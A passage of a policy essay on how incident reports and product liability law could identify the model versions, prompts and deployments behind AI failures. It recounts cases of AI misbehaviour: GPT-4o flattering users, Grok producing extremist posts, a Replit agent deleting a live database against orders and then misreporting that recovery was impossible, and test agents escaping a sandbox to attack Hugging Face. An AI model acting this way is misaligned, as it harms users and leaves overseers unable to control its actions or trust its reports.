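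A provider can explain all of this in the free-text boxes on what went wrong and why. But free text is hard to search, and a provider that doesn't think the weights matter has no reason to mention them. The box for a software version would help if the provider changed the version number every time it edited the prompt, but the form doesn't require that. The form also has a box for the system's number in the EU database, but an official couldn't use it to find the weights, because the database entry doesn't have to name the model either.

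### The EU code for the most capable models

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty under Article 55, to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay". The details are in a voluntary code of practice, which *AI Act Documents* reproduces. A company that signs the code agrees to report nine things:

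1. when the incident started and ended
2. the harm and who suffered it
3. the chain of events
4. the model involved
5. what material shows the model's involvement
6. what the company has done or will do
7. what it recommends that the authorities do
8. a root-cause analysis, including the model's outputs, the inputs and any safeguards that failed
9. any related patterns, such as near misses

The first seven belong in the initial report. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It keeps the records for at least five years.

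Of these texts, only the code's glossary recognises that one model may exist in many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. It defines "model" as the relevant version or versions, so a signatory that wrote only a product name under the fourth item would not really have answered it. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that it has no field for whether the report is initial, intermediate or final.

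| Duty | Subject of the report | Recipient | Deadline | Required details that identify the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A frontier model | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent danger to life | Only whether internal use was involved |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A frontier model | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent danger to life | Only whether internal use was involved |
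| AI Act, Article 73 (draft form) | A high-risk system | National authority, or in some cases the AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Database number, product name and model, serial and batch numbers, software and firmware versions |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the code | A general-purpose model with systemic risk | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 15 days for most serious harm; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious security breach, including theft of weights; 2 for critical infrastructure | The relevant model version, and later the inputs and outputs |

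The code would also cover the theft that SB 53 leaves out, because its five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights applies even if no one is injured.

The code is the only one of these that might lead to a report about the nurse. Signatories have to tell downstream companies and users how to report incidents to them, so the app's owner could alert the developer. The developer would then have to report within 15 days of learning that its model was involved in serious harm to someone's health. But it would be reporting on a variant it had never tested, running on a system prompt it had never read, and the code can't make the app's owner supply either.

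### Three failures in 2025

Real failures make it easier to judge how much a version or a prompt matters in a report. Three well-known failures from 2025 each came from a different layer.

**GPT-4o.** On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model became far too flattering. On 2 May OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with users, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Late on 27 April OpenAI edited the system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

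In less than a week, ChatGPT ran the old weights, the new weights with the old prompt, the new weights with an edited prompt, and then the old weights again, all under the name GPT-4o. A report that named only GPT-4o would have covered both the faulty version and the one OpenAI replaced it with.

On 8 July 2025, the Grok account on X, run by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised four days later and blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot. It said the update had been live for 16 hours and was independent of the underlying language model. The update had brought back old instructions, including ones to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering and not to worry about offending people. xAI removed the code and published the new system prompt.

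If a report had named only the model, inspectors would have tested weights that hadn't changed, and businesses using the same weights with other instructions might have been alarmed for nothing. But xAI's explanation was convenient for xAI. The instructions drew out something the weights could produce, and another company's model might have ignored them. An inspector with the exact weights and prompt could find out which layer failed by running the July instructions on other models and milder instructions on this one. Unless an inspector has both, the public has to take the company's word for it.

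**Replit.** Later that month, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, an online programming service. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it not to change anything. It then told him, wrongly, that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones and promised a mode in which the agent could plan but not act.

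Lemkin rolled back the database and Replit changed what its agents could reach, neither of which required retraining a model. Replit builds its agent on other companies' models, so a report naming only the model would have pointed to a different company and omitted the permission that made the deletion possible. The agent's mistaken claim about recovery is also a good reason to log what agents do instead of relying only on their explanations.

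Even if SB 53 had been in force in 2025, it probably would not have required a report on any of these incidents as the companies described them. Nobody had lost control of a frontier model in a way that injured someone, and the damage was far below $1 billion. High thresholds keep officials from receiving more reports than they can handle, but they also exclude many of the failures from which officials could learn the most about where faults arise.

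### The hacking incidents of 2026

The 2026 incidents in which models under test broke into outside systems are a harder case, because the models were not part of a product. Senior Commission officials responded on 31 July by saying that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

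It isn't clear that EU law requires a report in such cases. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a report OpenAI sent that the AI Act may not have required. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

One source of doubt is that Article 3 of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that leads to one of the listed harms. A model in a laboratory may not be part of any system on the market, and a break-in is not itself a listed harm. The code of practice does cover security breaches, but it is voluntary. A simple fix would be to define a serious incident for Article 55 in terms of the model and explicitly include testing and internal use. California's form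 has a field for internal use, but nobody would have to fill in the form for a break-in that injured no one unless it qualified as deception of the developer.

By late November, the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents without waiting for the definition to be settled (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### What public databases record

Since governments keep their reports confidential, most researchers rely on public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which draws largely on news stories, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. No one seems to have published how often their entries give a model version. Someone could estimate this in a few days by checking 300 randomly chosen entries for a version, a date of last update and a system prompt.

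The figure would probably be low. Journalists know the product's name, and often nobody outside the company knows more. Most early coverage of the three failures above was about ChatGPT, Grok and Replit. This limits what anyone can conclude from incident counts. If a database showed twice as many failures for one product as for another, the cause could be worse weights, a careless prompt, or more users.

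The European Commission (2025) wants reporting under Article 73 to align with the OECD's framework where possible. If the draft form had a box for the underlying model version, other countries might copy it.

### What a full record would contain

To tell the three failures of 2025 apart, a record would need the exact version of the weights, the variant and its parent, the system prompt, the tools and permissions, the instance's log, and the persona on display. It could use a register's identifiers for the weights, variant and deployment.

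The record should include the persona because the injured user will complain about "the nurse". Somebody then has to match that name to one of six system prompts and to the wording in use that day.

Most of this has to exist before anything goes wrong. act legal notes that by the time a provider hears of an incident, information about what led to it is often scattered and easily overwritten. In Arbel and colleagues' home-network story, a 72-hour reporting deadline would not have helped, because the Qwen agents had vanished and there was nothing left to report.

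Five of the six items take little storage because they describe the product, not the user. If the nurse app's owner edited all six characters' prompts every week and saved each new configuration as a 10-kilobyte file, a year would produce 312 files, or about three megabytes. Each conversation would then need only a short reference to the configuration it ran on.

A company that rents a model through an API can't compute a hash of the weights because it doesn't hold them. It may know only a name like GPT-4o, which the developer can point at new weights overnight. The developer would have to supply a precise version number with each answer and keep the old weights for as long as anyone might need to test them. At two terabytes per version, storage is a small expense for a developer of that size. Security is a bigger one, because every stored version has to be protected from theft.

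### The privacy of conversations

The sixth item, the log, has the most serious drawback, because it puts users' privacy at risk. If the app's 40,000 simultaneous conversations last 20 minutes on average, it handles about 2.9 million a day. At 100 kilobytes each, six months of conversations would take up roughly 52 terabytes, which would cost a trivial amount to store, perhaps $1,000 a month. But the company would hold around half a billion conversations about people's symptoms, medicines and fears, any of which a thief, a divorce lawyer or a curious employee might want.

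In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case that had nothing to do with the users. OpenAI had to keep saving new ones until September.

Investigators don't need most of that material. With the injured user's consent, they can read the relevant conversation. To learn whether the fault is general, they can load the saved configuration and test it with their own questions, without reading other users' conversations. If they need to know how many people received the same advice, the company can search its own logs and report a number. A short retention period, say 30 days, is enough for all of this if the company keeps a conversation longer once someone complains about it.

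Some harm surfaces too slowly for a short retention period. A user who stops taking a medicine on the nurse's advice may fall ill after two months. Testing the saved configuration won't always reproduce what happened, because long conversations can drift. A legislator has to accept some loss of evidence, and the right amount probably differs by product. For an agent like Replit's, a list of the commands it ran and the permissions it used would settle most questions, and the company could keep that list for years without keeping the chat. For a companion or a nurse, the chat is the evidence, and the company could let users choose to have theirs kept.

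Companies have their own reasons to object. A system prompt may be a trade secret, and a plaintiff could use a precise record as evidence. Confidential reporting addresses the concern about trade secrets. The Commission's draft form includes a statement that submitting it is not a conclusion that the system failed, which may slightly ease the concern about lawsuits. But a company could still decide that it is safer not to keep logs, so the duty to keep the record has to be separate from the duty to report.

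Someone also has to combine the information each company holds. In the nurse example, the developer can identify the original weights, and the app's owner has the fine-tune, the prompts and the logs. If each filed its own report under its own product name, an official might take them for two unrelated incidents. The first company to report would prevent this, with almost no extra work, by giving the other a shared incident number.

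## Who pays when many copies share one defect

Even if both companies in the nurse example report the incident well, the injured user still has to recover the cost of the injury from somebody. In a product liability claim, the user identifies a defective thing and sues whoever made it. The app's owner pays if the app is defective. If the weights are defective, the developer may also have to pay, and every other product built on them may have the same defect.

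### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It replaces a 1985 law and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The first published text had "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on that day under neither law. *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May. However, a directive works through national laws. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that with five days to go, Austria's government had not sent parliament a bill.

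Software counts as a product under the EU's new directive. According to its recitals, this includes AI systems, whether they run on a device or in the cloud, but information is not a product. The nurse app's owner might therefore argue that the nurse's advice is only information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held under the old law that a newspaper was not a defective product, although its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot composes its advice for each user, so a court could more easily treat a dangerous answer as a fault in the software. No court has yet ruled on this under the new directive.

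A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts consider how the company presents the product and who is meant to use it, so the persona matters. People can reasonably expect more safety from an AI presented as a nurse than from one presented as a pirate.

The directive's articles don't mention models or weights, but a "component" can be any intangible item built into a product, so the term probably covers both. If so, the user could sue one or both companies, depending on where the fault arose.

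| Source of the fault | App's owner | Original developer |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | Liable, even though it bought the component from someone else | Liable as the component's manufacturer |
| Fine-tuning | Liable | Probably not, unless its licence put the fine-tuning under its control |
| System prompt | Liable | Not if it proves that the app's design caused the defect |
| One long, unusual conversation | Liable if people could expect the app to stay safe in it | Liable only if a defect in the weights contributed |

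Fine-tuning is the least certain case. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it supplied the product. It loses that defence if the defect comes from a substantial modification within its control, and "control" includes consenting to the change. A developer that sold a licence expressly for fine-tuning might therefore remain liable for defects the fine-tuning introduces.

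If both companies are liable, the user can claim the full amount from either, and neither can use its terms of service to limit what it owes the user.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it also becomes a manufacturer. Product safety law determines which modifications are substantial. Where it sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if an unforeseen change in performance, purpose or type alters the danger. Computing power is irrelevant to the test. Suppose a clinic bought the finished app and rewrote one paragraph of the nurse persona's prompt so that it assessed chest pains. That change could make the clinic a manufacturer, although the clinic could escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part the change did not affect.

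### Proof, and harm the directive leaves out

The user has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. A court can order the companies to hand over relevant evidence, such as the prompt and the exact version of the weights, and must presume a defect if they refuse. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the user only needs to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. According to the recitals, courts should also presume that a product is defective if it lacks logging that the law requires.

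Another recital allows a court to find a product defective without examining it if it belongs to the same "production series" as one already proven defective. Its example is life-sustaining medical devices. Exact copies of a model's weights are more alike than any two pacemakers, so one successful claim could make thousands of others much easier. Variants are a harder case because fine-tuning might have removed the defect or created a different one.

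The directive compensates people, not companies, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss. It excludes data used for professional purposes, so it would not have helped the investor whose business database Replit's agent deleted. It also excludes purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the no-fault liability of a firm that sells an agent under its own brand with JPMorgan's decision to make customers bear the losses its AI agent causes.

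A second EU law might have filled some of these gaps, but in 2025 the European Commission withdrew the AI liability directive it had proposed in 2022. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new legislation in October 2026, while the centre-right replied that the AI Act was enough. One Green member wants the new law to cover testing and development. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows why a law might need to cover testing. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), about 700 OpenAI agents carried out the attack after escaping a test environment. OpenAI was running all of them, so nobody had to count the agents to find a defendant. But the product liability directive would not have applied, because the victim was a company and the models were still in testing.

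### American courts and bills

American product liability law varies by state, and much of it developed around physical goods. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* says courts are beginning to treat AI systems as products and cites *Garcia*, the settled Character.AI case. The nurse's user would probably sue both companies over the app's design and leave them to argue over who was at fault.

The *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a bill by Senators Durbin and Hawley that has not become law, would create a federal right to sue. Developers would be liable for defective design, failure to warn, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. A deployer would have the same liability if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise the court would dismiss the deployer from the case, provided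 the developer was a party and solvent. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could have to pay in the developer's place and then try to recover the money from the developer.

The nurse app's owner would probably count as a developer, because the definition includes anyone who designs or substantially modifies a product. The stand-in rule would matter more for a clinic that used the app unchanged. It would give a patient someone to sue even if an anonymous developer had published the weights, though a small clinic might not be able to pay.

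Bexis (2025) notes that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects, which are departures from the design, such as one car leaving the factory with a cracked axle. The omission matters less for AI than for cars, because a flaw from training is in every exact copy of the weights and so looks more like a design defect. A file corrupted in transit, or perhaps a botched compression, would be closer to a manufacturing defect.

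The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill the advocacy group wrote for state legislatures, ties liability more closely to the weights. It treats the frontier model itself as the product and its developer as the manufacturer, even after routine fine-tuning or prompt engineering. The developer can escape liability only by proving that somebody else altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration caused the harm. Distributors and deployers share liability if they helped cause the harm.

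If careless medical dialogues caused the nurse's bad advice, the EU directive would probably put the loss on the app's owner. The model bill would probably also let the user recover from the original developer if a court found the model defective.

The White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules to keep AI safe, but experts doubt that existing law covers rogue agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). To fill that gap, a Senate bill would make the operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

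### One firm or a hundred

A right to sue is worth little if the defendant has no money. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank addresses this problem in a November 2026 paper, presented in Solum's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Zucca treats legal personhood for AI as a financial privilege that separates an entity's assets from its owners' and limits the owners' losses to what they put in. Zucca studies when this privilege is compatible with efficient care, the level of precaution at which another dollar spent on safety would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm.

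The two main assumptions in its model are that AI entities cost almost nothing to create and that many of them run on the same underlying AI model.

The figures here and in the next part are illustrative and don't come from Zucca. Suppose a firm with assets of $1 million uses AI agents for 100 similar jobs, and a failure in any job would cause a loss of $500,000. If one job fails, the firm can pay in full. If the owner instead splits the firm into 100 entities with $10,000 each, the entity at fault pays its $10,000, or 2 percent of the loss, and the victim bears the other $490,000.

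Splitting also weakens the reason to be careful. If a job has a 1 percent chance of failing, the single firm expects to lose $5,000 on it and would pay $3,000 for a safeguard that removed the risk. The small entity expects to lose only $100, so its owner would not buy the safeguard.

A minimum capital requirement for each entity doesn't solve this. If the law required $50,000 instead of $10,000, the owner could still form 20 entities, and the one at fault would pay 10 percent. Zucca also finds that entities holding even a few units each preserve most of the liability shield.

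Owners were dividing businesses into thinly insured companies long before AI. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case, a man hit by a taxi alleged that its owner had split a fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum $10,000 of insurance. The state's highest court held that this was not in itself enough to make the owner personally liable. Each extra taxi company still needed cabs and drivers, while an AI-run company may need little more than a registration and a key.

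### When every copy fails at once

The 100 jobs in the illustration might all fail together because the agents share a defective model. The losses would then come to $50 million, against the same $1 million of assets.

| | One firm with $1 million | 100 entities with $10,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| One job fails, causing a loss of $500,000 | Pays 100 percent | Pays 2 percent |
| All 100 fail, causing losses of $50 million | Pays 2 percent | Pay 2 percent |

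Splitting the firm makes a large difference when one job fails but none when they all fail, so a rule against splitting wouldn't help with shared defects. The problem of shared defects doesn't depend on AI personhood either, since 100 ordinary small companies that licensed the same weights would also have it.

Insurance usually covers losses too large for one company, but it works best when losses are independent. Suppose 100 companies each have a 1 percent chance a year of causing a $500,000 loss. If the failures are independent, an insurer expects one a year. With $2 million, enough for four losses, it could pay every claim in more than 99.5 percent of years. If a shared defect makes all 100 companies fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $50 million in the other. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs 25 times as much money available.

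Real deployments fall between these extremes because system prompts and fine-tuning can affect whether a flaw in the weights surfaces. Nobody appears to have published a good estimate of how often products built on the same model fail together, and an insurer would need one to set a price.

Zucca concludes that the incentives of the model's developer matter most, and that under current rules the developer bears only a small fraction of the harm the model's defects cause. The paper compares this to securitisation, in which a lender bundles loans and sells investors the right to the repayments. The lender may then care less about whether the loans are sound, so regulators require it to keep at least 5 percent of the risk. The developer is like the lender, and the victims are like the investors, except that the victims never chose to take on the risk and could not price it.

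In the illustration, a shared failure causes victims $49 million in losses that the deployers can't pay. If the chance of that failure is 1 percent a year, the expected unpaid loss is $490,000 a year. Suppose removing the defect would cost the developer $100,000 a year. A developer that had to bear 5 percent of the unpaid loss would expect to save only $24,500 a year by removing the defect, so it would leave the defect in place. Zucca finds that efficient care would require the developer to bear nearly all of the loss that deployers can't pay. If outsiders can't observe the developer's safety work, it would have to bear the full harm its defects cause.

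Capital rules borrowed from insurance could miss the worst cases. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive 99.5 percent of years. If the shared failure had a 0.4 percent chance a year, a rule using that standard would require no capital for it. Reducing the chance to 0.1 percent would prevent $150,000 of expected harm a year, but it wouldn't lower the developer's capital requirement, which would already be zero. Zucca therefore wants legislators to judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by whether companies stay solvent.

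### Owners, insurers and developers

To counter splitting, Zucca proposes adding up liability across entities under common control. In the illustration, a victim of one failure could then collect from all 100 entities and recover the full $500,000. American courts can already hold a company's owners liable for its debts, but *Walkovszky* shows how reluctant they can be to do so. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns that giving AI a similar shield would worsen the moral hazard that limited liability already creates. Adding up liability would help victims much less when separate customers own the entities, as they might with the AI-run companies that Arbel and colleagues propose.

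Compulsory insurance would help those customers' victims. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes proposals for an AI "person" that would have to carry insurance, with its human creators liable only for egregious conduct. An insurer could refuse to cover agents that keep no logs or charge more for a poorly tested model. But small deployers can't repair the weights, so higher premiums would influence the developer only if enough customers left. Insurers might also exclude shared failures from their policies, which would leave victims without cover when they most needed it.

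Making developers liable for defects in their models, and requiring them to hold capital against those claims, puts the cost on the companies that can fix the weights. This is the best of these remedies for a shared defect, but it needs to be combined with the rule on common control. Otherwise a developer could put each model in its own thinly funded subsidiary and recreate the problem one level up.

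Contracts can also shift the cost back. The Future of Life Institute says frontier developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to smaller firms that can do little to test the model. Its bill would void any promise by those firms to cover a frontier developer's losses. The EU directive protects the injured person from such terms but mostly leaves companies free to divide the cost among themselves.

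### Deployments the developer could not foresee

Developers object that they can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model, and that making the original developer pay for harm caused by the nurse's system prompt would punish it for someone else's decision. The developer might respond by refusing to license the model for medical use, even to careful companies. A publisher of open weights couldn't reliably refuse, because it doesn't choose its users.

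This objection is strong when the fault lies in one deployment, but much weaker when many unrelated products fail in the same way, since the developer could have tested the weights they share. A law could limit the developer's liability to defects already present in the weights. The hard cases arise when a small and fairly ordinary fine-tune brings out a fault that the developer's tests did not show. Courts would have to decide whether a reasonably safe model should withstand that much further training.

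Under the EU directive, a developer is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product, or if nobody could have discovered it with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the developer controlled the product. EU countries may remove the second defence for particular kinds of product. Weights published outside any commercial activity are exempt, so a company that builds them into an app bears the liability alone. The directive's articles don't specify whether a company that publishes weights to attract paying customers is acting commercially.

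Each of these limits is defensible, but together they could leave thousands of people injured by the same undiscoverable defect with nobody to sue, or only small companies that have already gone bankrupt. For such cases, the directive allows countries to set up compensation funds, preferably without public money. Developers are the obvious contributors, perhaps in proportion to how much people use their models. A flat levy wouldn't reward safer developers, so contributions should also depend on each model's record. American nuclear law has a similar shared scheme, which requires every reactor operator to contribute after a sufficiently serious accident at any plant. This gives operators a reason to monitor one another's safety, and a shared fund might do the same for the few companies that train the largest models.
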